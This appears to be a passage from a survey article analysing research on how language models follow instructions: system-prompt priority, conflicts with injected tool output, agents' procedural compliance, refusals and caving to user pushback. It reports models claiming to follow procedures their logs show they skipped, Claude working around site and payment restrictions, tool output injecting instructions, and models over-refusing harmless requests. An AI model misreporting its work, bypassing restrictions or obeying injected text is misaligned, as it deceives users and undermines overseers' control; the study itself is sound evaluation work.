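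However, the compliance rate in condition C doesn't show why a model followed the system prompt. The system prompt comes before the user's message, so a model that always followed the first instruction would score 100% without giving the developer any special authority. Condition D measures how the model treats the same two instructions when both come from the user. The difference is the System Authority Delta:

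$$\text{SAD}=P(\text{follows the system prompt in C})-P(\text{follows the first instruction in D})$$

Suppose two models both follow the system prompt in 60% of conflicts. If one model follows the first instruction in 30% of condition D responses, its delta is +0.30, so moving an instruction into the system prompt makes the model more likely to follow it. If the other follows the first instruction in 60% of condition D responses, its delta is zero, and the system prompt has no effect beyond its position.

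Llama 3.1 8B had a delta of −0.29. It followed the system prompt in 10% of conflicts, averaged over several wordings. The delta uses only the plain wording, but if the rate there was also 10%, the calculation is

$$0.10-0.39=-0.29$$

The model would then have followed an instruction 39% of the time when it came first in the user's message, and only 10% of the time when it came from the developer.

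| Group | Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt adds authority | Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| | Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Little or no effect | Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| | Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| System prompt reduces compliance | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

Within the Gemma 4 family, the delta rises with size, from −0.03 for the smallest model to +0.45 for the largest. Size alone doesn't produce the effect, because Llama 3.3 70B is larger than any of the Gemma models yet scores almost the same as Llama 3.1 8B.

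Gemma 3 provides a useful check on the measure because its input format has no separate place for a system prompt. The software adds the developer's text to the user's message instead, so conditions C and D are nearly identical and the delta should be close to zero, which it is. Gemma 3 pointed out the contradiction in 34% of its responses, but this did not make it more likely to follow the developer's instruction.

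Firmer wording makes some models follow a system prompt's rule more often. When the rule was described as taking absolute priority, gpt-oss-20b followed it 27 percentage points more often than with the plain wording. The same change had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity just before it began to write. It predicted with 97% balanced accuracy which instruction the model would follow, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the constraints and their wording. On four kinds of conflict, steering the model by pushing this activity in a chosen direction raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model recognised the developer's authority, since any model that sometimes follows each party must differ internally between the two cases.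 The steering result is better evidence that developers could change the behaviour, though steering sometimes produced odd text. In one response, the model was told to use the present tense but avoided the past tense by switching to the future, and the verifier accepted it.

### Role, label or order

The delta compares splitting two instructions between a system prompt and a user message with putting both in one user message. It therefore reflects changes in both the sender and whether the instructions share a message.

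Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated the effects of three things that an instruction's source usually determines: its position in the input, the role that the chat format assigns to its message, and any label in the text, such as "Operator policy". They kept each instruction's wording fixed and varied how it reached the model.

Two 2025 benchmarks had not separated these effects. According to Laddha and colleagues, IHEval tested 13 models on conflicts involving system prompts, user messages, conversation history and tool output, while *Control Illusion* tested six models on conflicts between system prompts and user messages. Both found that models often failed to follow the intended order of priority. *Control Illusion* also found that a phrase such as "CEO requires" in a user's message influenced models more than the system role did, which suggests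 that an instruction's wording can matter more than whether it comes from the system prompt or the user.

The new study used 1,080 scenarios with up to five incompatible instructions each. In one scenario, the model must write data, and five sources each demand a different style for the field names, such as camelCase or snake_case. The sources are the operator (the developer), a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session. Programs scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. The study tested the Qwen models both with and without reasoning.

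These are the ranges within each family, counting only replies that followed one of the competing instructions:

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First instruction wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator's instruction, sent first, beats a later one | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

The first two rows compare a user's instruction with a saved note, both in user messages, so the system role plays no part. Splitting the two into separate messages lowered the first instruction's share by 20 to 61 points. A model that ignored roles could therefore have a negative System Authority Delta. If it followed the first instruction 75% of the time within one message and 50% across two, its delta would be −0.25, close to the results for the Llama models. Laddha and colleagues didn't test Llama,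 so its low scores could reflect either the system role or the split between messages.

A cleaner test keeps the messages separate and changes only the role. Laddha and colleagues put the operator's instruction first, in either the system message or a user message, with the same wording and label each time. For tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, putting the instruction in the system message made every model less likely to follow it over the conflicting one, by 6 to 49 points. The role itself may not be the cause, because these chat formats also put the descriptions of available tools in the system message, alongside the instruction.

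In formatting tasks, which had no tools, the drop disappeared in all 14 models, and the system role helped gpt-oss by 11 to 14 points. Those tasks are closest to the ones in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, so the results support gpt-oss-20b's positive delta. They also make it more likely that the split between messages explains at least part of Qwen2.5's negative delta.

The differences between model families fit what developers have disclosed about training, since OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developers above users. But gpt-oss's lead over Qwen shrinks when the count includes replies that followed none of the instructions. With those replies included, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's first instruction 51% of the time, down from 76%, and gpt-oss-20b followed it 35% of the time, down from 63%. Qwen3.5 122B, which is similar in size to gpt-oss-120b, followed it about 30% of the time.

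Under OpenAI's rule, a model should follow the later of two conflicting user messages, but gpt-oss followed the earlier one slightly more than half the time. This isn't necessarily a failure, because one of the messages was a note from "an earlier session", which a model could reasonably treat as older than the user's current request even when the note appeared second.

Models follow a priority rule much better when the prompt states it. Laddha and colleagues tagged each instruction with a number and told the models that the lowest number wins. Qwen3.5 122B chose correctly in 76% of decided replies without reasoning and 95% with it, although it usually dropped the operator's instruction when there were no numbers. It can rank instructions, so much of its poor performance on ordinary conflicts must have another cause. In conflicts without numbers, reasoning made most Qwen 3 models more likely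 to follow the operator but most Qwen 3.5 models less likely.

Replies rarely mentioned the conflict, whichever instruction the model followed. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of decided replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged.

### Results for commercial models

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In one set of conflicts, the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions. In the other, text returned by a tool contains an instruction the user never gave, such as to write the whole reply in capitals. IHEval supplied ready-made tool calls and results, but part of *IH-BENCHMARK* lets the model choose its own calls in simulated coding, retail and health-support jobs.

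The benchmark has 2,323 conflict scenarios, and each model attempted them five times. The scores give equal weight to each category of requirement:

| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (no reasoning) | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 95.6% | 93.0% |
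| Gemma 4 31B (no reasoning) | 92.3% | 77.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (no reasoning) | 71.7% | 53.2% |
| GLM-5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

The newest GPT and Claude models here already scored close to the maximum, though their developers have since released newer ones. Claude scored higher than Grok here, whereas on IFBench Grok 4.20 led every Claude model by more than 20 points. Reasoning raised both scores for all three models that appear with and without it.

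McCauley and colleagues also ran 365 scenarios without a conflict, on which the models averaged 96.6% in the first set and 98.3% in the second. Conflict therefore accounts for most of the failures. It accounts for a smaller share of DeepSeek's failures, because DeepSeek passed only 87% of the conflict-free scenarios in the first set.

An OpenAI model judged at least part of 41% of the scenarios. It agreed with human labels on all 300 responses checked, so its errors are probably too rare to affect the large gaps. The half-point difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is too small to rank them.

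Models' compliance varied widely with what the system prompt required. They stayed within permitted topics and opinions 94% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one tool 90% of the time but a ban on all tools only 53% of the time, perhaps because a total ban more often leaves them with no way to do what the user wants.

A user's request can also conflict with the system prompt without the user knowing it. In one scenario, the system prompt bans the word "example" and the user asks for the meaning of "e.g." and a couple of examples. Indirect requests like this lowered average compliance slightly, from 85.8% to 83.1%, but lowered Grok 4.20's from 96.3% to 86.3% when reasoning was enabled.

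Developers can improve compliance by stating that a rule holds even if the user asks for an exception. On matched scenarios, this raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. When the system prompt also dictated the exact refusal to give, the average fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. The scoring may explain these drops, because a response had to both keep the original rule and give the prescribed refusal.

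Conflicts with tool output depend even more on whether the model knows the intended order of priority. If a user asks for a summary of some emails and the tool output says to write in capitals, a model could follow both instructions. To ignore the second, it has to know that text from a tool carries no authority. On average, models kept to the format the user expected in 50% of such cases, but when tool output told them to close unrelated support tickets, they refused in 94%. Some of the failures may therefore come from treating a harmless formatting request as compatible with the task.

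Grok's results support this explanation. With reasoning, it scored 31.0% when the system prompt didn't mention how far to trust tools, and 88.9% when the prompt gave a detailed warning. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored almost the same without the warning, 31.6%, but only 35.2% with it. A developer could largely fix Grok's problem with a better prompt, but not Nova's.

IH-Benchmark has no equivalent of condition D, and the instruction that should take priority always comes first. The system prompt precedes the user's message, which precedes the tool output. A model that simply followed the earliest instruction could do well on both sets, while one that favoured later text would do badly. The smaller Qwen 3 models favour later messages in Laddha and colleagues' tests, which may help explain why Qwen3 235B scored 5.4% on tool output.

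GPT and Claude are unlikely to have scored high by following the earliest instruction, because a model that did this would also ignore users who changed their minds. Adding conversations in which the user replaces an earlier request would test this directly, since the model should then follow the later request.

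## Instructions about how to do the work

Some instructions specify a procedure as well as a result. For example, an agent told to send a customer a confirmation may also be told to check the stock list before confirming the order. The confirmation may read the same whether or not the agent checked the list, so a tester who sees only the message can't tell whether the agent followed the second instruction.

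Suppose a user asks two agents to open three invoices one at a time and report any errors. Both reply, "I read each invoice individually and found one error, in invoice 2." These replies aren't enough to establish whether either agent opened the invoices one at a time, so testing this requires a record of the agents' actions. Agents act by calling tools, such as a program that opens a file, and the software that runs an agent can log every call.

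| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the log | Open invoice 1; open invoice 2; open invoice 3 | Check invoices 1 to 3 in one batch |
| Found the error | 1 | 1 |
| Followed the procedure | 0 or 1? The log gives 1 | The log gives 0 |

Some instructions about method leave traces in the finished work. If a programmer tells an agent to use a particular command in a script, a tester doesn't need a log to check whether the agent used it, because the command would appear in the script.

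### What models say and what they do

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) compared what models said about their method with their logs. In the main task, a model had to check 50 files. It had one tool that opened a single file and another that checked many files at once. The study tested whether the model read each file individually.

The verbal compliance rate is the share of sessions in which the model writes that it follows the procedure. The actual compliance rate is the share in which the model followed it, according to the log.

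$$\text{compliance gap}=\text{verbal compliance rate}-\text{actual compliance rate}$$

With the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions to follow the procedure, which required reading files individually, but it never did. The other five models never read files individually with that prompt either, although the rate of verbal agreement across all six was at least 90%.

Because the gap is a difference between two averages, it can miss false claims. Suppose a model claims to comply in five sessions where it doesn't, and makes no claim in five others where it does. Its claimed and actual compliance rates are both 50%, so the gap is zero even though every claim was false. The share of claims that are false would better measure whether a user can trust them.

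### How far the result depends on the task

Shin tried four versions of the prompt, with ten sessions per model for each. The scores are the average share of files that the model read individually:

| Model | "Check these files" (default) | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
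| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 48% | 62% |

The default wording, "check these files", doesn't mention a method. The paper doesn't say clearly whether it came with an instruction to read each file individually, though Claude's claims of compliance suggest that it did. If there was no such instruction, a batch call broke no rule. Even if there was one, adding a single explicit ban still brought four of the six models to 90% or more. Either way, the zeros don't show how models respond to a clear instruction.

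GPT-4o's 0% and Llama's 10% under the explicit ban are better evidence of non-compliance. The "deadline tomorrow" results are harder to explain. The paper argues that models take shortcuts when one is available, and a deadline should make a shortcut more attractive, yet three models read every file individually.

In another experiment, removing the batch tool raised the average across three models from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini went to 100%, and Llama went to 24%. Without the batch tool, following the procedure may be the only way a model can check the files, so the rise mainly shows that two of the models could follow it. One corrective message also worked in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it with the default prompt.

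Compliance varied widely across five kinds of task:

| Model | Record reasons | Report after each file | Compare three sources | Mask private data first | Read files individually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 90% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 52% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
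| Mistral Small 24B | 88% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 97% | 63% | 20% | 4% | 0% |

The third task required the model to read three sources individually before comparing them. Claude did this every time, so it does not generally avoid reading things one by one.

In the masking task, the model had to scan for personal data and mask it before starting its analysis. There was no batch tool, so that shortcut can't explain the 4%. Shin attributes the contrast with the first column (an audit trail of the reasons for each decision) to preference training. People reward answers that give reasons, but they can't tell from an answer whether the model masked the data first.

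This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure or vary what training had rewarded, and the tasks differ in other ways. Giving reasons is close to what chatbots do anyway, while masking requires several steps in a fixed order. The masking task also lacks a control for ability, which the file-reading task gets by removing the batch tool.

### What the theorems assume

The paper also presents two theorems. According to the first, the gap is inevitable when training rewards only a model's text, the user's benefit depends on the model's actions, and the same text can accompany different actions.

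These assumptions imply that the reward can't distinguish a model that reads every file from one that writes the same report after a batch call, but not that training will produce the second model. To reach that conclusion, the proof also assumes that training encourages claims of compliance while the model's actions tend towards shortcuts, which is the behaviour it was meant to explain.

The assumption about rewards also doesn't fit all current training. Reinforcement learning on agent tasks can reward the results of the agent's actions, such as code that passes its tests, although the reward may still not depend on the method used. Shin acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover rewards based on logs of tool calls.

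The second theorem concludes that no person or model can detect the gap from text alone. Let *Y* be the text and let *B* be 1 if the model followed the procedure and 0 if it didn't. The theorem concerns the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict:

$$D=B-\mathbb{E}[B\mid Y]$$

The proof assumes that *D* is independent of *Y*. If the model complies with probability $p(y)$ when it writes text *y*, then *D* is either $1-p(y)$ or $-p(y)$. Unless the text fully determines whether the model complies, *D* can be independent of *Y* only if $p(y)$ is the same for every text. So the proof assumes that the text contains no information about compliance, which is close to what it is meant to show.

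The paper's data suggest that text contains some information about how the model worked. Nine people who saw only the text of 29 sessions agreed little with each other, and their majority verdict identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. But language models judging the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among three answers. Still, when the same report could result from either procedure, only a record of the actions can show which one the model used.

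### Earlier tests of procedure

Shin goes too far in concluding, from a survey of about 75 benchmarks, that none measured whether a model followed the user's procedure. In the paper's own comparison, two earlier benchmarks, τ-bench and COMPASS, partly measure process, and a third, SpecEval, does so for rules written by developers. AgentOrca, from March 2025, tested whether agents followed operating routines and constraints on their use of functions. Comparing models' claims with their logs may still be new.

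Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, also tested instructions about tools. They took system prompts from 50 real agents, including the coding assistant Cursor, and paired them with user requests to make 707 instructions, which average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Some constraints ban or require a tool, and others apply only under a stated condition. Programs, GPT-4o or both checked the responses.

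| Model | All constraints | Tool constraints | Conditional constraints | Instructions followed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 43.2% | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 43.2% | 35.1% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1% | 43.2% | 35.6% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9% | 44.4% | 41.4% | 22.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.6% | 43.3% | 36.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 43.5% | 36.6% | 19.9% |

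The models differed little on tool constraints, with all 15 scoring between 39.8% and 45.7%. The small Llama model did as well as GPT-4o. Either these constraints were about equally hard for every model, or something in the scoring limited all the models' scores.

Qi and colleagues examined 50 tool errors from each of four models. The most common errors were using a banned tool and omitting a required one, and the reasoning models omitted required tools more often. The researchers also removed the condition from the conditional constraints that models had failed, so that the requirement always applied. More than 30% of the failures then disappeared, which suggests that the models could meet those requirements but had misjudged whether they applied.

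AgentIF scores only a model's final response, including any tool calls written in it. It can detect a call to a banned tool in that response, but it doesn't track an agent's actions over a long job.

Restrictions matter more when an agent can act on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions instead of stopping, for example to get data that required a fee or evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

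### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

Many agents can now load "skills", folders of instructions for a particular kind of job. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* used about 500 published skills to generate about 1,000 tasks, mostly in software. Each of 19 models attempted the tasks with and without the relevant skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored goal completion and instruction-following separately, each out of 100, based on the finished work and the agent's logs.

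In one task, the agent has to repair a script that uses an outdated tool for the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The goal criteria include downloading the right model to the right folder. The instruction criteria include using the new `hf` command throughout and never the old `huggingface-cli`. Without the skill, the agent in the paper's example used the old command.

| Model | Agent software | Instructions, without skill | Instructions, with skill | Goal, with skill |
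|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 59.8 | 88.0 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 49.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | Claude Code | 51.2 | 85.0 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenHands | 55.1 | 81.6 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 56.5 | 79.9 | 96.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 48.0 | 77.5 | 95.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code | 48.7 | 60.1 | 92.0 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | Claude Code | 40.1 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
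| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenHands | 36.3 | 57.3 | 84.3 |

With the skill, 14 of the 19 models scored above 90 for goal completion. GLM's and Kimi's scores differ by 5 points for goal completion but by 25 points for following instructions.

The comparison between GLM and Kimi is one of the cleanest in the study because both ran in the same agent software and scored about the same without the skill. GLM gained 34 points from the skill and Kimi gained 11. These gains are better evidence of instruction-following than the final scores, because agents often follow a skill's conventions by default, and both models scored above zero without it.

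Agents in the study were told that the relevant skills were available, but Kimi may not have read them closely, or at all. The scores don't distinguish this from reading the instructions and not following them.

Comparisons between Claude, GPT and Gemini are less certain because each family ran in different software. The judge was also a Claude model, so bias could explain Claude's lead of 1 to 3 points over GLM, though it is much less likely to explain a gap of 25 points.

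Skills that set out a concrete workflow changed behaviour most. Average instruction scores rose by 38 points for processing media files, but by only 17 for testing and code quality, where skills tend to give general principles. Specific steps may be easier to follow. They are also less likely to match what an agent would have done anyway, which leaves more room for improvement.

### One rule across a long coding session

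Programmers often put standing rules for a coding agent in a file such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The usual advice is to keep these files short and place important rules carefully. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used 1,650 sessions with Claude models to test whether such choices matter.

The rule required agents to begin every function (a named block of code) they wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, and a program checked all 16,050 of these functions. The comment is trivial to write, so lack of ability can't explain its absence. It never appeared in sessions without an instruction file. Because it is visible in the finished code, the program could score compliance without a log.

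| Feature of the instruction file | Versions compared | Functions marked |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five places, top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these features had a detectable effect. The evidence for no effect is strongest for length and contradiction, where a separate statistical analysis favoured that conclusion. For position and the number of files, the study can't rule out differences smaller than about 6 points. Results might also differ for files much longer than 500 lines.

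The task mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 71.3% of functions when building a new analytics page but 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. The two tasks differ in too many other ways for this gap to show that changing old code is harder than writing new code.

Compliance also tended to fall during a session. Each additional function was associated with 5.6% lower odds that the agent would mark it. If an agent started with a 75% chance of marking a function, which is odds of 3 to 1, then ten functions later its odds and chance would be

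$$3\times0.944^{10}\approx1.69\qquad\qquad\frac{1.69}{1+1.69}\approx63\%$$

The decline wasn't steady, though. Compliance didn't decline overall when the task was building a login system. On the analytics page, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and recommends replicating it before relying on it.

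These averages don't show how rarely an agent followed the rule throughout a large job. In the main experiment, 756 of 1,150 sessions contained at least one unmarked function. The agent left only 82 functions unmarked across the two smallest tasks, so at least 674 of the failed sessions came from the three larger tasks. Those three tasks had 690 sessions in total, so the agent marked every function in at most 16 of them, or about 2%.

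The larger model wasn't always better. With the same instruction file, Claude Opus 4.6 marked 54.9% of functions, while Sonnet marked 67.7%. Opus 4.7 marked 82.0%, but it ran in newer software with reasoning on by default, and that figure excludes sessions where it asked a question instead of writing code.

The agent mentioned the rule in 112 of the 1,150 sessions. It marked 72.0% of functions in those sessions and 62.8% in the others. Mentioning the rule was therefore a weak sign of compliance, and most compliance occurred in sessions where the agent never mentioned it.

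## Refusing, complying and giving way under pressure

Suppose a user who wants to stop a program asks, "How do I kill a Python process? Answer in two sentences." Llama 2 refused a version of this question, responding that it couldn't help to harm "any living being, including a Python process". A two-sentence refusal like that would meet the format constraint without helping the user.

Willingness is a separate facet because a model that formats its answers perfectly can still refuse a harmless request, carry out a harmful one, or drop a correct answer when the user objects. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) separated formatting from willingness by filling the prompt with earlier answers that all began with a fixed phrase, then making a harmful request. Some models used the phrase even when they refused, while others dropped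 it when refusing.

### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

A single refusal rate can't show whether a model refuses the right things. If half the requests in a test are harmful, a model that refuses only those and a model that refuses only the harmless ones both have a refusal rate of 50%. Researchers therefore use two error rates:

$$\text{over-refusal rate}=P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmless request})$$

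$$\text{harmful compliance rate}=P(\text{unsafe answer}\mid\text{harmful request})$$

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both for 21 open models, using four sets of English prompts. OR-Bench has harmless requests that sound dangerous, along with some harmful ones. XSTest pairs safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. ToxiGen contains hate speech about particular groups, and BOLD contains mostly harmless text about people. A judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

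| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 0.1% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The Qwen2.5 models do well on both measures, so a model doesn't have to refuse harmless requests in order to refuse harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, does badly on both.

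Al Hasan and Biswas report a correlation of −0.032 between the two error rates and conclude that they are almost unrelated. That result depends heavily on one model, Airavata. The correlation in the published OR-Bench rates is close to zero with Airavata and about −0.38 without it. Among the other models, those that refuse more harmless requests tend to comply with fewer harmful ones, though the sample is too small to be sure.

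The XSTest rates in the paper are probably too low. They are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that the denominator was all 450 XSTest prompts, but only 250 of those are safe. Llama 3 8B's published over-refusal rate of 4.2% would then be 19 refusals, which is 7.6% of the safe prompts.

Over-refusal is also easier to measure than harmful compliance. When a second judge, Qwen2.5 32B, labelled the same responses, the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance on ToxiGen at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. In a manual check of 50 cases where the judges disagreed, the human reportedly agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those counts are impossible if each case had two different labels, so the check doesn't show which judge is better.

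The judges disagreed most about partial help and answers with disclaimers, which some current models produce often. *DeflectBench* (2026), which asks models to write fallacious arguments, found that about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.7's outputs included disclaimers that undercut the argument. The other three models nearly always either refused or complied without comment.

### Whether families refuse alike

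Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that refusal and compliance vary less within model families than between them. The five Qwen models fit this pattern well, refusing between 2.6% and 3.4% of harmless ToxiGen prompts across three generations and a tenfold range of sizes.

Llama doesn't fit nearly as well. The paper describes a small rise in refusals on ToxiGen, from 6.6% for Llama 2 to 8.6% for Llama 3.1, but Llama 3, released between them, refused 17.1%. Llama 3.3 70B refused 2.0%, and its OR-Bench results are closer to those of an early Qwen model than to those of earlier Llama models. The paper's tests found no significant family effect on over-refusal (p = 0.07) or harmful compliance (p = 0.14).

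The evidence is stronger for a related claim, that later training matters more than architecture. Qwen2.5 32B complied with none of the harmful OR-Bench requests, while the version that DeepSeek trained on R1's output complied with 15.7%.

Tests of newer models also show large differences within families. *BioTIER* (2026) gave 52 models biology questions, some that they should refuse and some that they should answer. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the questions it should have refused, GPT-5 nano 59.6% and GPT-5 mini 46.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused far fewer than the larger Claude models, which were the strictest of all. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which used prompts with images, newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, though Claude still refused most.

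### What developers report

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, rarely allow a comparison between companies. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests when tested with attempts to get forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in refusing harmful requests, but it doesn't show how often Astra wrongly refuses harmless security work. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro, such as a 0.10% change on a text safety test, and describes unjustified refusals as low.

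Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. Evaluations therefore need to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

A refusal may come from separate safeguards rather than the model itself. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 has "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about usage policy, wellbeing and bias. The safeguards send some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. But according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs, because the system flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity. Counting these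 refusals as failures would measure the safeguards as well as the model's ability.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on who asks. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk, so its error rates can differ between accounts.

### How the Model Temperament Index measures giving way

Jeong's Model Temperament Index, from April 2026, compares how readily models follow formatting instructions with how readily they change an opinion when a user pushes back. It covers ten models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, all run at temperature 0.

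The formal compliance score is the share of formatting constraints that a model meets, such as writing exactly three sentences or using no adjectives. A program checks each constraint.

For stance compliance, the model first gives an opinion on a debatable question, such as whether remote work is more productive than office work. The user then objects five times:

1. politely disagreeing
2. confidently asserting the opposite
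3. citing an authority
4. applying emotional pressure
5. questioning the model's competence

After each message, a program looks for phrases that signal the model's position. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the position reverses at least once. Jeong also records the average turn of the first flip and calls it "number of flip". *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) calls this the "turn of flip" and uses "number of flips" for how often a model changes sides.

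| Model | Formal compliance | Flip rate | Average turn of first flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.947 | 0% | never |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.931 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.901 | 100% | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.893 | 70% | 2.6 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 0.870 | 0% | never |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.840 | 50% | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.829 | 30% | 1.0 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.738 | 0% | never |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.681 | 70% | 3.3 |

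Qwen3 and Gemma 2 are almost equally good at formatting, but Qwen3 never changed its stated opinion and Gemma 2 always did. The flip rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that each model was tested on about ten questions. Even with so few questions, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A low flip rate is hard to interpret, though, because a model that never commits to a position can't reverse it. The tenth model, an untuned version of Llama 3.1, also had a flip rate of zero, but it scored only 0.500 on formatting and probably wasn't sticking to a position.

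### What "fully independent" can mean

Jeong calls the two kinds of compliance "fully independent", because their correlation across the nine tuned models is 0.002. To see how precise that is, convert the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal (Fisher's transformation). The standard error on that scale depends only on the number of models:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\approx0.408$$

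The 95% confidence interval is then

$$\tanh\left(0.002\pm1.96\times0.408\right)\approx(-0.66,\ 0.67)$$

The data are compatible with a fairly strong link, positive or negative. With nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and most real relationships between behaviours would be weaker than that.

The correlation depends heavily on two models. Removing SmolLM2 alone makes it about 0.32, while removing Phi-4 mini alone makes it about −0.25. Seven of the nine models have formatting scores between 0.83 and 0.95, and Phi-4 mini and SmolLM2 account for nearly two-thirds of the variance in those scores. They pull the correlation in opposite directions because one never flipped and the other usually did.

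Jeong acknowledges that the narrow range could have suppressed the correlation, but argues that it can't explain Qwen3, which had the highest formatting score and no flips. That is true, but one such model rules out only a near-perfect link between the two behaviours.

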